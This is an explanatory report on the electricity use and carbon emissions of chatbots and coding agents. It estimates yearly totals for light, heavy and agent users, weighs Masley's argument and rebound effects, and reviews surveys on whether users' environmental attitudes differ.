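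Nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in electricity per token. By Epoch AI's method, an H100 chip running Kron's model would process about 225 tokens a second. Each of Wickham's chips processes about 4,500, or 20 times as many, while drawing about twice as much power. The newer chip accounts for some of this, and the models also differ.

The kind of token probably matters most. Epoch AI's chip speed is for generating output tokens, but Kron applies it to every token, including those the model only reads. Wickham's speed comes from a benchmark and is so high that it almost certainly counts mostly input tokens. His own use was also mostly input, since about 91% of his Kimi K3 tokens were cached and less than 1% were output.

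Other sources fit this explanation. The energy estimates that Hausfather published on The Climate Brink for his coding agent run from 0.02 to 0.10 kWh per million tokens, and the table converts them at the US average:

| Source | Carbon per million tokens | Tokens counted | Hardware included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 2.9 kg | Answers of 400 tokens, output only | Yes |
| Kron | 0.44 kg | All tokens, at the same rate | Yes |
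| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.37 kg | 100 input and 300 output | No |
| Wickham | 0.05 kg | Agent work, about 90% cached | No |
| The Climate Brink | 0.01 to 0.04 kg | Agent work, about 96% cached | No |

Carbon per token falls as the share of output falls, although the models and chips also differ between rows. Google's prompt can't go in the table because the company hasn't published how many tokens the median prompt contains. Ren also criticizes this omission.

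A rate of around 0.4 kg per million tokens is reasonable for short chats but far too high for agents. Kron calculates that a Meta employee who used 281 billion tokens in a month caused about 120 tonnes of emissions. A count that large almost certainly comes from agents rereading their own records, and at Wickham's rate the emissions would be about 14 tonnes.

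## What does one person's use add up to in a day or a year?

Someone who asks a chatbot a few short questions a day uses about 1 kWh of electricity a year. A heavy user of the same apps might use 15 kWh, and a programmer who relies on coding agents can use around 2,000 kWh. These totals depend on how many questions people ask, what they ask for, and how they group them into conversations.

### How a conversation grows

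A chatbot app usually sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so each message takes more reading than the one before. Suppose every message has 50 tokens and every answer has 300. The first turn sends 50 tokens. The second sends 400, made up of the first message, its answer and the new message. Each later turn sends 350 more than the last, and the tenth sends 3,200. Over *n* turns, the total is:

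Input tokens = 50 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 + 300 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A ten-turn conversation uses 2,750 + 13,500, or 16,250 input tokens. Asking the same ten questions in separate chats would use only 500. A 20-turn conversation uses 67,500, about four times as many, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

Real conversations look much like this example. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes a collection of 90,000 ChatGPT conversations in which users' messages averaged 53 tokens and answers averaged 187. At those lengths, a ten-turn conversation would total about 11,300 input tokens. Half of all turns included more than 3,200 tokens of history, about as much as the tenth turn in the example. Users had chosen to share these conversations, so they may be longer than usual.

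At the rates Patkar and colleagues assumed for GPT-4o, the ten-turn conversation takes 6.1 Wh and the ten separate chats take 2.8 Wh. The conversation has more than 30 times as many input tokens but uses only about twice the energy, because the model writes 3,000 tokens in both cases.

Even 6.1 Wh is probably too high, because it assumes that none of the history is cached. When the researchers behind *SwiftCache* (2026) ran shared ChatGPT conversations through a server with a cache, 90.7% of the lookups succeeded, and the first token of a reply arrived after 0.11 seconds instead of 0.72. If reading a cached token takes 10% as much energy as reading a new one, which is what Hausfather assumed for his coding agent, the conversation takes 3.1 Wh:

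| Ten questions and answers | New input tokens | Cached input tokens | Output tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate chats | 500 | 0 | 3,000 | 2.8 Wh |
| One conversation, all history cached | 500 | 15,750 | 3,000 | 3.1 Wh |
| One conversation, nothing cached | 16,250 | 0 | 3,000 | 6.1 Wh |

Caching matters more as conversations get longer. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) measured single calls to a mid-sized open model, with and without caching, at input lengths up to 32,672 tokens. The energy of a cached call rose by only 0.0023 joules per input token, or 0.02 Wh at the longest input. The energy of an uncached call included a part that grew with the square of the input length. That part was 0.23 Wh at the longest input but only about 0.002 Wh at 3,200 tokens, so it hardly matters in a ten-turn chat. In a very long conversation without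 caching, it would make total energy use rise faster than the square of the number of turns.

This saving is temporary. *PATTON* (2026) explains that a common serving program keeps the stored results only until it needs the memory for something else. Asking one more question in a long chat can therefore use much more energy the next morning than while the conversation is still going.

### What starting a new chat saves

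The simplest way to avoid the rereading is to open a new chat when the subject changes. Ruf and Detyniecki (2025), in *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers*, tested this on 30 days of records from an organisation's internal chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The log had 190,120 requests. After removing the system's automatic requests to title new conversations, along with some irregular conversations, they had 144,247 requests in 40,065 conversations, or 3.6 per conversation.

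The log recorded token counts and times but not what anyone wrote, so Ruf and Detyniecki couldn't see when the subject changed. They used pauses instead, and assumed that someone who came back after a long break had moved on to something new. They then recalculated the input as if the person had started a new chat at that point:

| Pause that triggers a new chat | Conversations affected | Reduction in input tokens |
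|---|---|---|
| More than 24 hours | 372 | 2.2% |
| 30 minutes or more | 5,073 | 19.1% |

Nobody in the study changed their habits, so these savings are simulated. The pauses are also a rough guide to when people change subject, as Ruf and Detyniecki acknowledge. Someone may return from lunch to the same document and still need the history, or change the subject three times in ten minutes.

A 19.1% cut in input tokens also saves a much smaller share of electricity, about 11% without caching and 3% with it if energy divides between input and output as in the ten-turn example. The saving is probably closer to 11% for chats that people resume after a long break, since the server is more likely to have discarded the cached results by then.

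Ruf and Detyniecki estimate that the change would have saved the organisation 25 to 69 kg of carbon emissions in the month. That is 0.17 to 0.48 g per request, more than the whole location-based footprint of Google's median prompt (0.09 g). They scaled up a measurement of a smaller public model to the presumed size of GPT-3.5-turbo, and the result is almost certainly too high for a current chatbot.

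### How often people use chatbots

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Information searches were the most common use, at about four in ten adults, while a quarter or less made or edited images or videos. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) gives the frequencies:

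| How often | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 51% |
| Several times a week or less | 25% |
| About once a day | 8% |
| Several times a day | 12% |
| Almost constantly | 4% |

About half of chatbot users don't use one every day. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 34% among people aged 30 to 49 and 7% among those 65 and over. These surveys miss some AI use, because six in ten adults also read the AI summaries above search results, and many of them may never open a chatbot.

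People can't easily remember how many messages they send, so message counts have to come from the companies. Kron's calculation for July 2025 gives an average of 3.4 ChatGPT queries a day for each weekly user, including days when the person doesn't open the app. The average has probably risen since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, based on a sample of accounts opened since October 2025. The sample left out anyone who sent no messages for 28 days after opening an account, so it overrepresents people who kept using the service. If the average user had increased their use by as much, they would now send about five messages a day.

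Images are still a small part of the average person's use. By November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, who made 1.5 billion images a week, an average of 1.25 each, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that 7.8% of messages involved making, analysing or finding images and other media.

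Some people use chatbots much more than average. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that "frontier users" use seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user. If she meant messages, that would be about 24 a day. But she mentioned coding and deep research, so she may have meant computing power, and a few demanding tasks can use a lot of it.

### Checking a published daily figure

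Jegham's team, who estimated GPT-4o's energy use from its response speed, also estimated a daily total, assuming eight queries a day. They put eight short queries at 3.73 Wh, but their estimate of 0.421 Wh per short query gives 3.37 Wh, so they probably swapped the last two digits. Their total for eight medium-length queries, 9.71 Wh, is calculated correctly.

They give a margin of error of 0.36 Wh for the day, which is the margin for one query (0.127 Wh) multiplied by the square root of eight. This method is right if the errors are independent, so that a high estimate for one query tends to cancel a low one for another. But some of the errors affect every query in the same direction, above all the guess that the server handles eight requests at a time. In the team's test of that guess, a batch of four raised the energy per query by about 80%, and a batch of 16 cut it by 43%. The day's total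 could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 6 Wh.

Eight queries a day may also be too many for an average user. Jegham and colleagues base their yearly total on a billion queries a day in December 2024, when ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. That is 3.3 queries a day per weekly user, close to Kron's 3.4. Eight could still be right for people who use ChatGPT every day.

They write that limited daily use can take as much electricity as charging two smartphones, which they put at about 10 Wh. That comparison fits only the medium-length queries. It also understates the electricity a phone needs, assuming 5 Wh per phone when Ritchie's calculator gives about 20 Wh for a full charge. On Ritchie's figure, a day of medium-length queries uses half of one charge, and a day of short ones uses about a sixth.

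### A light user

The first yearly total is for someone who sends five short text prompts a day and makes one image a week. That is slightly more than the average ChatGPT user sent in 2025. The low end uses Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt. The high end uses Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

The 1,825 prompts in a year use 0.44 to 1.1 kWh. The 52 images add between 0.02 and 0.14 kWh, based on AI Energy Score's measurements of open image models and Google's ratio of total to chip energy. The total is 0.5 to 1.2 kWh a year, less than one ten-minute electric shower uses.

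The high end also allows for some longer questions. Jegham and colleagues assume that one ChatGPT query in five is medium-length, which brings their average to 0.58 Wh. The range wouldn't apply to someone who regularly uses a reasoning model, but most people probably don't. Ostrovsky writes that over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, which use little computing power for reasoning.

Ostrovsky also calculates that an average American household would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. One percent of the household's daily 29,000 Wh is 290 Wh, which is 483 messages at 0.6 Wh each, or about 1,200 at Google's figure of 0.24 Wh.

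### A heavy chatbot user

The second person works with a chatbot all day but doesn't use agents. Suppose they have five ten-turn conversations a day, put five hard questions to a reasoning model, upload one 10,000-token document and make two images. This is nearly 60 prompts a day, about 17 times the daily average for a ChatGPT user in 2025.

| Daily use | Central estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
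| Five ten-turn conversations | 16 Wh | 16–31 Wh | Patkar and colleagues' rates, with and without caching |
| Five reasoning answers | 20 Wh | 11–35 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues, middle half of estimates |
| One 10,000-token document | 3 Wh | 2–4 Wh | Assumed rates and benchmarks |
| Two images | 3 Wh | 1–5 Wh | AI Energy Score, with overhead added |
| Total per day | 41 Wh | 29–75 Wh | |
| Total per year | 15 kWh | 11–27 kWh | |

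The five reasoning answers use more than the 50 ordinary ones. Replacing them with ordinary answers would nearly halve the total, saving far more than starting new chats would.

Generating one five-second video clip a week would add 0.2 kWh a year with the most efficient of the models Delavande and colleagues tested at that length, and nearly 22 kWh with the least efficient. The higher figure is more electricity than everything else this person did with a chatbot in a year would use.

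### A user of coding agents

The third total comes from Wickham's log of his own use of coding agents over about 6.3 months, between May and November 2026. He paid $5,871 for about 6.0 billion tokens, mostly across eight models. Of those tokens, 97.5% were cached, 1.9% were new input and 0.6% were output. Reading the output alone would have taken more than a year at one token per second.

Wickham knew the energy per token for only one of these models, Kimi K3, which he had estimated at 0.14 kWh per million tokens. He based that estimate on a benchmark of about 6,000 tokens a second for each chip. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* lists the measurement as 6,083 tokens a second on agent coding work, which resembles what he was doing. The test holds each user's speed at 50 tokens a second, and a faster service would use more energy per token. The hardware also matters, and Nvidia's older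 B200 produced only about two-thirds as many tokens a second per chip.

For the other models, Wickham assumed that energy rises in line with price, so that a model which costs ten times as much per token also uses ten times as much electricity. He paid an average of $0.69 per million tokens for Kimi K3, which gives 0.20 kWh per dollar. Applying Kimi K3's energy per token to everything would be simpler, and it gives a lower result:

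| | Scaled by price | Scaled by tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.20 kWh per dollar | 0.14 kWh per million tokens |
| Use in 6.3 months | $5,871 | 6.0 billion tokens |
| Electricity in 6.3 months | About 1,200 kWh | About 840 kWh |
| Electricity in a year | About 2,200 kWh | About 1,600 kWh |

The gap comes mainly from Anthropic's Fable 5, which processed 24% of his tokens but accounted for 43% of his spending, because it cost about 2.5 times as much per token as Kimi K3. The price method therefore assigns it about 2.5 times as much energy per token. This could be right if Fable 5 is a much larger model. But a price also covers chips, research and profit, and companies that sell closed models can probably charge higher margins than companies that compete to host an open one. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity used to process a dollar's worth of tokens would cost two cents, so prices could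 differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to energy. Wickham himself calls the assumption that companies price their models rationally "probably not very reasonable".

Hausfather's records suggest a similar order of magnitude. At a central estimate of 150 Wh each, his 1,138 prompts come to about 170 kWh in eight weeks, or 1,100 kWh over a year at the same pace. He used more tokens per week than Wickham but assumed less energy per token. At the rates Hausfather considered, Wickham's 6.0 billion tokens would need between 120 and 600 kWh for the 6.3 months, well below either total in the table.

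Both men use agents far more than most people. Couch's median Claude Code session used 41 Wh, so someone who ran one such session on 250 working days would use about 10 kWh a year, less than the heavy chatbot user. Energy use among agent users therefore varies at least a hundredfold, and the number of tokens processed is a much better guide to it than whether someone uses an agent.

### Compared with a home, a car and a plane

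Ostrovsky's figure for an average American household, 29,000 Wh of electricity a day, comes to about 10,600 kWh a year. Wickham's home in Houston uses about 21,500 kWh a year, largely for summer cooling. The 2,200 kWh his agents use in a year therefore equals about a tenth of his household's electricity but about a fifth of an average household's.

To compare chatbot use with driving and flying, the table below converts electricity use to carbon emissions at the US average of 348 g per kWh. Jegham and colleagues equate 14 g of emissions with driving 50 metres in a petrol car, or 280 g per kilometre. Wickham estimates that his 137,000 km of flights in a year emitted 25,400 kg, or about 185 g per kilometre.

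| User | Electricity per year | Share of an average US household's | Carbon per year | Same carbon by petrol car | Same carbon by plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5–1.2 kWh | About 0.01% | 0.2–0.4 kg | 0.6–1.5 km | 1–2 km |
| Heavy chatbot user | 11–27 kWh | 0.1–0.3% | 4–9 kg | 13–34 km | 20–50 km |
| Coding agents, at Wickham's level | 1,600–2,200 kWh | 15–21% | 560–780 kg | 2,000–2,800 km | 3,000–4,200 km |

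Using Masley's carbon intensity of 548 g per kWh for American data centers would raise every carbon figure and distance in the table by more than 50%. Wickham's estimate also leaves out training the models and making the chips.

A light user's prompts emit as much in a year as a drive to a nearby shop, and a heavy chatbot user's emit as much as one short car trip out of town. Wickham's agents emit far more. By his own estimate they emit 780 kg a year, about as much as one passenger's share of a flight from New York to Los Angeles, or a sixth of the 4.6 tonnes a year that Jegham and colleagues' comparison implies for a petrol car. They also use 5,700 litres of water a year, while his garden's irrigation system uses 240,000. His 45 flights in twelve months emitted more than 30 times as much carbon as the agents.

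## If each prompt costs so little, does individual use matter?

Someone who only types questions into a chatbot barely reduces their environmental impact by cutting back. Andy Masley, a blogger and former physics teacher, has argued this in a series of posts, and a Carnegie Endowment podcast calls him "the most influential debunker of data center myths". Most replies concern the effects of a billion people using chatbots and companies building data centers to serve them, and they don't depend on a higher figure per prompt.

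### Masley's argument

In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley estimates that an average prompt emits 0.28 g of carbon, including training and hardware. The average American emits about 150,000 times as much every day. By his estimate, skipping one flight to Europe saves as much carbon as 10 million prompts emit, and a year of eating vegan saves as much as a million prompts emit. Someone sending five prompts a day would take about 5,500 years to reach 10 million.

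In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley writes that it takes about 1,000 prompts to raise an American's daily emissions by 1%, though his own figures give 1,500. He adds that reading 1,000 answers of 100 words would take six and a half hours, and that someone who spends the day reading isn't driving or shopping.

Masley's last argument is that campaigners should focus the little attention people give the climate on clean power, electric cars and flights, since polls show that only 23% of Americans have thought a lot about climate change. In the original version of the post, he says activists would do better to help people switch to green heating than to encourage them to hang-dry their clothes, and chatbots matter less than clothes dryers. But the polls don't show that worrying about prompts displaces attention to anything else.

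The carbon comparison is sound for text, but not for every use of AI. Masley himself avoids AI video because of its energy use. Coding agents are a bigger exception. Wickham's agents emit an estimated 560 to 780 kg a year, two to three times what Masley says a vegan diet saves. The point about time also fails for coding agents, because an agent keeps working while its user does something else.

### What a billion users add up to

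The most common reply is that small amounts add up. Masley agrees that total emissions grow with the number of users, but says the share doesn't: if prompts are a hundred-thousandth of each person's emissions, they are about a hundred-thousandth of everyone's. By his figures, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, at 0.28 g each, come to about 0.26 million tonnes a year. He gives two estimates for all AI in 2024, 30 and 43 million tonnes, or roughly 0.1% of world emissions. ChatGPT's text prompts would be less than 1% of either estimate. If long answers made the average prompt emit six times as much, that share would be about 5% at most.

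So most of AI's energy demand comes from something other than people typing questions. In a passage Willison quotes, Ritchie also regards AI's total energy demand as a real problem but individual chatbot queries as a relatively small part of it.

Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Enlit World, an energy trade site, reports from the same research that AI-focused data centers used 50% more, even though the power needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If both figures hold, those data centers did the equivalent of about 15 times as many of the previous year's tasks. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* attributes the growth to video, reasoning and agents. People who start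 using these can't rely on estimates for short questions.

Critics also argue that user demand justifies building data centers and the gas turbines that power some of them. RNZ's *Does adding 'please' and 'thank you' to ChatGPT really waste energy?* compares AI to infrastructure, where use leads directly to energy demand. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, reports that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, largely data centers, than the world invests in oil and gas production.

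The growth also affects the kind of power data centers use. Ostrovsky writes that they got about 60% of their energy from nonrenewable sources in 2020 and about 65% in 2026, because developers have been installing gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. Near xAI's data center in Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels spiked after the company brought in turbines. Masley replies that the climate responds to total emissions, so a tonne from a new plant does no more harm than a tonne from an old one. That is true of carbon dioxide, but the turbines also pollute the air for people who live nearby. He accepts that Memphis was a serious problem but calls it an outlier.

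Another reply is that companies set many of the defaults. As AI becomes cheaper to run, companies add it to search engines, office software and devices, and *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) points out that they can defend each addition as marginal. Most people who read an AI summary above their search results never asked for one. By Oviedo and colleagues' estimate, if a company that handles a billion prompts a day changed its settings so that one in ten got a long reasoning answer, the extra electricity used in one day would be about as much as a million light users consume in a year.

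### The rebound effect

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that reducing the environmental impact of each prompt does not guarantee a smaller total impact. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. A rebound effect is extra use that results from greater efficiency and cancels some or all of the saving. When the extra use is greater than the saving, economists call it Jevons' paradox.

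Google reports a 33-fold fall in the energy used by its median prompt. With a fall that large, total electricity use drops by 97% if people send the same number of prompts. If they send ten times as many, the total still drops by 70%, and the rebound in use cancels about 28% of the expected saving. The total rises only if they send more than 33 times as many.

Luccioni and her co-authors describe several kinds of rebound:

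- **Direct:** efficiency makes a product cheaper, so people use more of it.
- **Indirect:** the savings lead to more use of something else. Their example is AI features that encourage people to replace phones and household appliances.
- **Economy-wide:** the change alters production across many industries, which is the hardest kind to measure.

Their main evidence for a direct rebound in AI is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million data-center chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each generation was more efficient. Efficiency and consumption rose together, but sales might have grown just as fast without the efficiency gains. They also concede that similar alarms during the dot-com boom proved wrong. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of the research, calls work on such system-wide effects limited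 and mostly conceptual.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that a direct rebound also requires demand to rise when the cost falls. A reader commenting on Masley's *Jevons’ Paradox* objects that electricity is only about 10% of the cost of running AI chips, so saving it hardly changes the price. But most of Google's 33-fold gain came from better models, which also need less chip time, and chips are the larger expense. Users of a free chatbot see no price, and the company decides how to use the spare capacity. It can raise the daily limits, switch on a reasoning mode or train a larger model.

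Masley answers that a rebound does harm only if it raises emissions across the whole economy. Making solar panels emits more carbon in total than it did in 1980 because the world makes so many more of them, but the panels prevent far more emissions than their production causes. He cites an International Energy Agency scenario in which widely adopted AI cuts emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, three to four times what data centers would emit. This argument is a weak defence of chatbots in particular. Ostrovsky notes that many of the possible savings would come from older kinds of machine learning that manage heating or power grids, and Eco-Business reports that the energy sector is struggling to adopt such tools.

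### Google's electricity use

Google is the best available test case because it has published both a falling figure per prompt and a rising total. Its electricity use rose from 31 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025, according to *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026). Joshi, a climate writer, calls this easily the largest increase in the company's history and says it almost certainly reflects generative AI.

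So the falling energy per prompt did not reduce Google's total. To say how much of the extra 12 TWh came from chatbots, one would need the number of prompts and the average energy of each, and Google has published neither. A generous guess still sets a rough limit. Suppose the Gemini app received as many prompts in 2025 as ChatGPT did, 2.5 billion a day, and that every one of them was new that year:

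| Assumed energy per prompt | Electricity in a year | Share of Google's increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh (Google's median) | 0.2 TWh | 2% |
| 0.6 Wh (with a share of model development) | 0.5 TWh | 5% |
| 1.7 Wh (Oviedo and colleagues, one answer in ten is long) | 1.6 TWh | 13% |

Text conversations in the app therefore probably explain a small part of the growth, and AI as a whole probably explains much more. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that Google's data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, more than double their use in 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Axios puts Google's total at roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level, so consumption was already climbing before 2022, by up to about 20% a year. Continued growth at that pace would explain at most about half of the 2025 increase.

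The other half or more is growth on top of the old trend. It could include training Gemini models, AI summaries in search, video generation and the computers that Google rents to other companies, and no published figure separates these. Google's chief sustainability officer writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) that the company's AI infrastructure is growing faster than the grid is getting cleaner. That confirms the direction but doesn't show how much of the growth comes from chatbots.

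Google's figures are compatible with a rebound but can't prove one, because that would require knowing how much AI Google would have run if its models had stayed inefficient. It might have built fewer data centers because each answer would have cost too much, or more of them to keep up with its competitors.

### What one more prompt adds

Masley's 0.28 g is an average that divides the emissions from running and developing AI among all prompts. He starts from 0.3 Wh per prompt and raises it to 0.5 Wh to include training, which takes about 40% of the electricity AI uses in the United States. At the carbon intensity he uses, this gives 0.27 g, and chip manufacturing brings the total to 0.28 g.

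The marginal effect is what changes when someone sends one more prompt. The company has already trained the model and bought the chips, so the prompt adds only the 0.3 Wh of electricity, which emits about 0.16 g. Even that is too high in the short run, since it includes idle machines, and a server already answering a hundred people draws little extra power for one more. But gas power stations often meet extra demand for electricity, and if they supplied all 0.3 Wh, the prompt would emit about 0.19 g. One more prompt today therefore emits somewhere between almost nothing and 0.2 g.

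Over a longer period, companies buy servers to match demand. The server in Oviedo's formula spends 0.13 seconds on a 300-token answer, so it can write about 660,000 of them a day, using about 206 kWh. If the company adds one such server for every 660,000 extra daily prompts, a person who starts sending one more prompt a day has a 1 in 660,000 chance of triggering the purchase. The expected increase is 0.31 Wh a day, the same as the average energy per prompt. The long-run effect of a regular habit is therefore close to the average energy used to answer each prompt, plus a share of the hardware's footprint.

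This supports Masley's central claim. By any count, a text prompt causes less than a gram of emissions, and giving up chatbots is one of the least effective ways for a person to help the climate. His claim that chatbots lower people's emissions is much weaker, because it depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe while the oven heats up, for example, hasn't given up a car journey to do so.

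Demand does lead to construction, as critics say, but each user is responsible for only a share of it. Blaming each user for a whole gas plant would count the same plant millions of times. If chips are scarce, cutting back may not save electricity, because the company can give the freed capacity to another customer. The rebound argument is about what companies do with efficiency gains, which doesn't increase the environmental impact of any single prompt.

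The reply about defaults is the strongest, because a company's decision changes millions of prompts at once and so has a large marginal effect. Gilbert (2025), writing for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, accordingly calls for less focus on individual use and more transparency from AI companies about the climate impact of developing their models. For individuals, the decisions that matter most are whether to run agents for hours and whether to generate video.

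## Do heavier users hold different environmental attitudes?

It isn't clear whether heavy chatbot users care more or less about the environment than other people do. In the most relevant survey, students who used AI more often were slightly more aware of its environmental impact and found it harder to cut down on using it. Polls show that Americans are becoming more worried about that impact, but the published results don't separate heavy users from everyone else.

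### Possible links between use and attitudes

If heavy users did turn out to have different attitudes, there could be several reasons:

- People who worry about the environment may avoid AI, which would leave the less worried as its heaviest users.
- People who use AI often may come across more information about its costs.
- Users may play down the cost of something they don't want to give up.
- Chatbots may shift users' views through what they write about the climate, which researchers have tested in experiments with conversations.
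- Something else, such as age, may affect both how much people use AI and what they think about the environment.

Several of these could be true at once. If worried people avoid AI while frequent users learn more about its costs, the two effects could cancel out, and a survey would find no difference.

AI might also affect the attitudes of people who never open a chatbot. Van der Ven, Corry and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Social Media May Exacerbate the Climate Crisis*, argue that researchers who count only the emissions from making and running technology miss its indirect harm. In their view, generative AI and social media undermine the optimism, focus, creativity and truthfulness societies need to address climate change. They call this a skeptic's perspective and propose it as a research agenda, so it is an argument, not a measured effect.

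Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Digital social networks* (2025) describes how this might happen. Social media platforms often favour emotionally charged posts, and generative AI can write highly persuasive ones. If van der Ven and his co-authors are right, much of the damage would also reach light users and non-users, who read the same posts, so a survey comparing heavy users with light ones would not detect it.

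### A survey of 316 students

Rai, Bhandari and Al-Absi (2026), in *Environmental Awareness and Perceived Responsibility regarding Generative AI*, surveyed 316 undergraduates at Kyungdong University's Global Campus in South Korea. They scored how often each student used generative AI (the Total AI Usage Score, or TUS) and compared it with the student's answers on other scales, each running from 1 to 5:

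| Scale | What a high score means | Correlation with use |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI Environmental Awareness Score (AAS) | The student knows that AI uses a lot of electricity and water, and that its hardware involves mining and electronic waste | 0.20 |
| Responsible AI Attitude Score (RAS) | The student thinks the impact is serious, accepts some personal responsibility and wants the university to teach about it | 0.13 |
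| AI Reduction Feasibility Score (RFS) | The student would find it easy to use less AI for environmental reasons | −0.15 |
| General Environmental Concern Score (GCS) | The student worries about environmental issues in general | Not reported |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Its square is roughly the share of variation that two scales have in common, which here is 4% for awareness and about 2% for each of the other two. The negative number means that heavier users found it slightly harder to cut down, not that they care less.

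When Rai and colleagues took awareness, general concern and other factors into account together, awareness and concern still predicted a responsible attitude, but frequency of use no longer did. This doesn't rule out an effect of use. If using AI teaches students about its environmental impact, and that knowledge makes them feel responsible, comparing students with equal awareness would hide the effect.

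Rai and colleagues measured both AI use and general environmental concern but didn't publish the correlation between them, which would answer the question most directly. Every correlation in their table is statistically significant, so they may have left this one out because it wasn't. If so, in their sample of 316, it would be between about −0.11 and 0.11, which is close to no relationship.

The survey's measure of use also limits what it can show. Students reported only how often they used AI for their main purpose, so someone who mainly used a chatbot to study, and did so once a day, would have counted as a once-a-day user even if they also chatted with it all evening. The lowest answer was once a week, so the scale had no option for students who avoid AI.

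More than three-quarters of the sample studied computing or AI. Students in the Smart Computing department were the most aware of AI's footprint, while business students were the most concerned about the environment in general. Field of study could explain part of the link between use and awareness if computing students use AI more and hear more about data centers in class.

Rai and colleagues also cite a 2025 study from India by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which less frequent users expressed stronger intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways. They write that their own result agrees with it, but the two results are opposite. Both could still be right, because the Indian study measured intentions and the Kyungdong scale mostly measures beliefs.

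### Knowing that there is a cost, and knowing its size

People who use AI often do seem to understand it better. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a survey of 330 people, found a correlation of 0.41 between how often people used the technology and how well they said they understood it. That is twice the Kyungdong figure for awareness of the footprint. Using AI may have taught people how it works, or people who already understood it may have been quicker to start using it.

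Before testing the chatbot that showed people energy estimates, Patkar and colleagues surveyed 77 people, most of whom used AI tools several times a week or more. The respondents reported high awareness of AI in general, but 88% misjudged how much energy a chatbot uses, some guessing too high and others too low. All but three had some concern about technology's environmental impact. Nearly half said energy data would influence how they used AI, but only 30% supported usage limits based on energy.

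Australians had a similar difficulty in online focus groups run by the team of Deborah Lupton, a professor at the University of New South Wales. *Australians aware of AI's environmental costs* (2026), a summary by her research centre, ADM+S, reports that the participants used AI for work and leisure and had generally heard about its electricity and water use, often from the news or social media. Few had connected this with their own use. One said of AI, "I always think of it as a tiny thing in your phone."

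The participants remembered vivid comparisons best, such as the claim that one prompt can kill a tree, or that having a chatbot write one sentence is like pouring five litres of water down the drain. Five litres is more than 100 times the 45 mL that Mistral attributes to a 400-token answer, and thousands of times Google's figure for its median prompt, even after adding the water used by power stations. The research centre sees the popularity of these comparisons as a reason to make AI's impacts more visible and relatable. But someone who believed the claim about the tree would probably score high on awareness in a survey like the Kyungdong one, while someone who knew that a prompt uses a fraction of a watt-hour might score lower.

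### Do concerned people stay away from AI?

About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and few seem to have stopped or stayed away mainly because of the environment. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons, and six in ten called lack of interest a major one, but the environment wasn't among the five. Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI* (2025) did include the environment. Of 517 non-users, 12% gave environmental impacts as a main reason and 53% said they didn't need AI.

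Inflection AI's *Taking no seriously* has a much higher figure because of how the company asked the question. Inflection, which develops AI itself, first asked 101 non-users to explain in their own words why they hadn't used it. The most common answer was that they had no need. It then showed them a list of 25 possible reasons, from which they chose an average of 6.2 each. Environmental impact came first, chosen by 62%.

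The 12% is probably closer to the share of people whom environmental worries keep from using AI, because Verasight asked for main reasons. People who choose an item from a long list see it as a drawback, but they might have stayed away anyway.

Researchers have few non-users left to study among British students. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 for the *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, and 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year. Some students said environmental impact put them off using AI, but more chose the risk of being accused of cheating, or of getting false or biased results.

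Advance HE, a British higher education charity, found that only 70% of the students it surveyed used generative AI. More than half said that ethical and environmental concerns discouraged them. That figure combines the two kinds of concern, so many of these students could have been thinking about plagiarism or artists' jobs rather than the climate.

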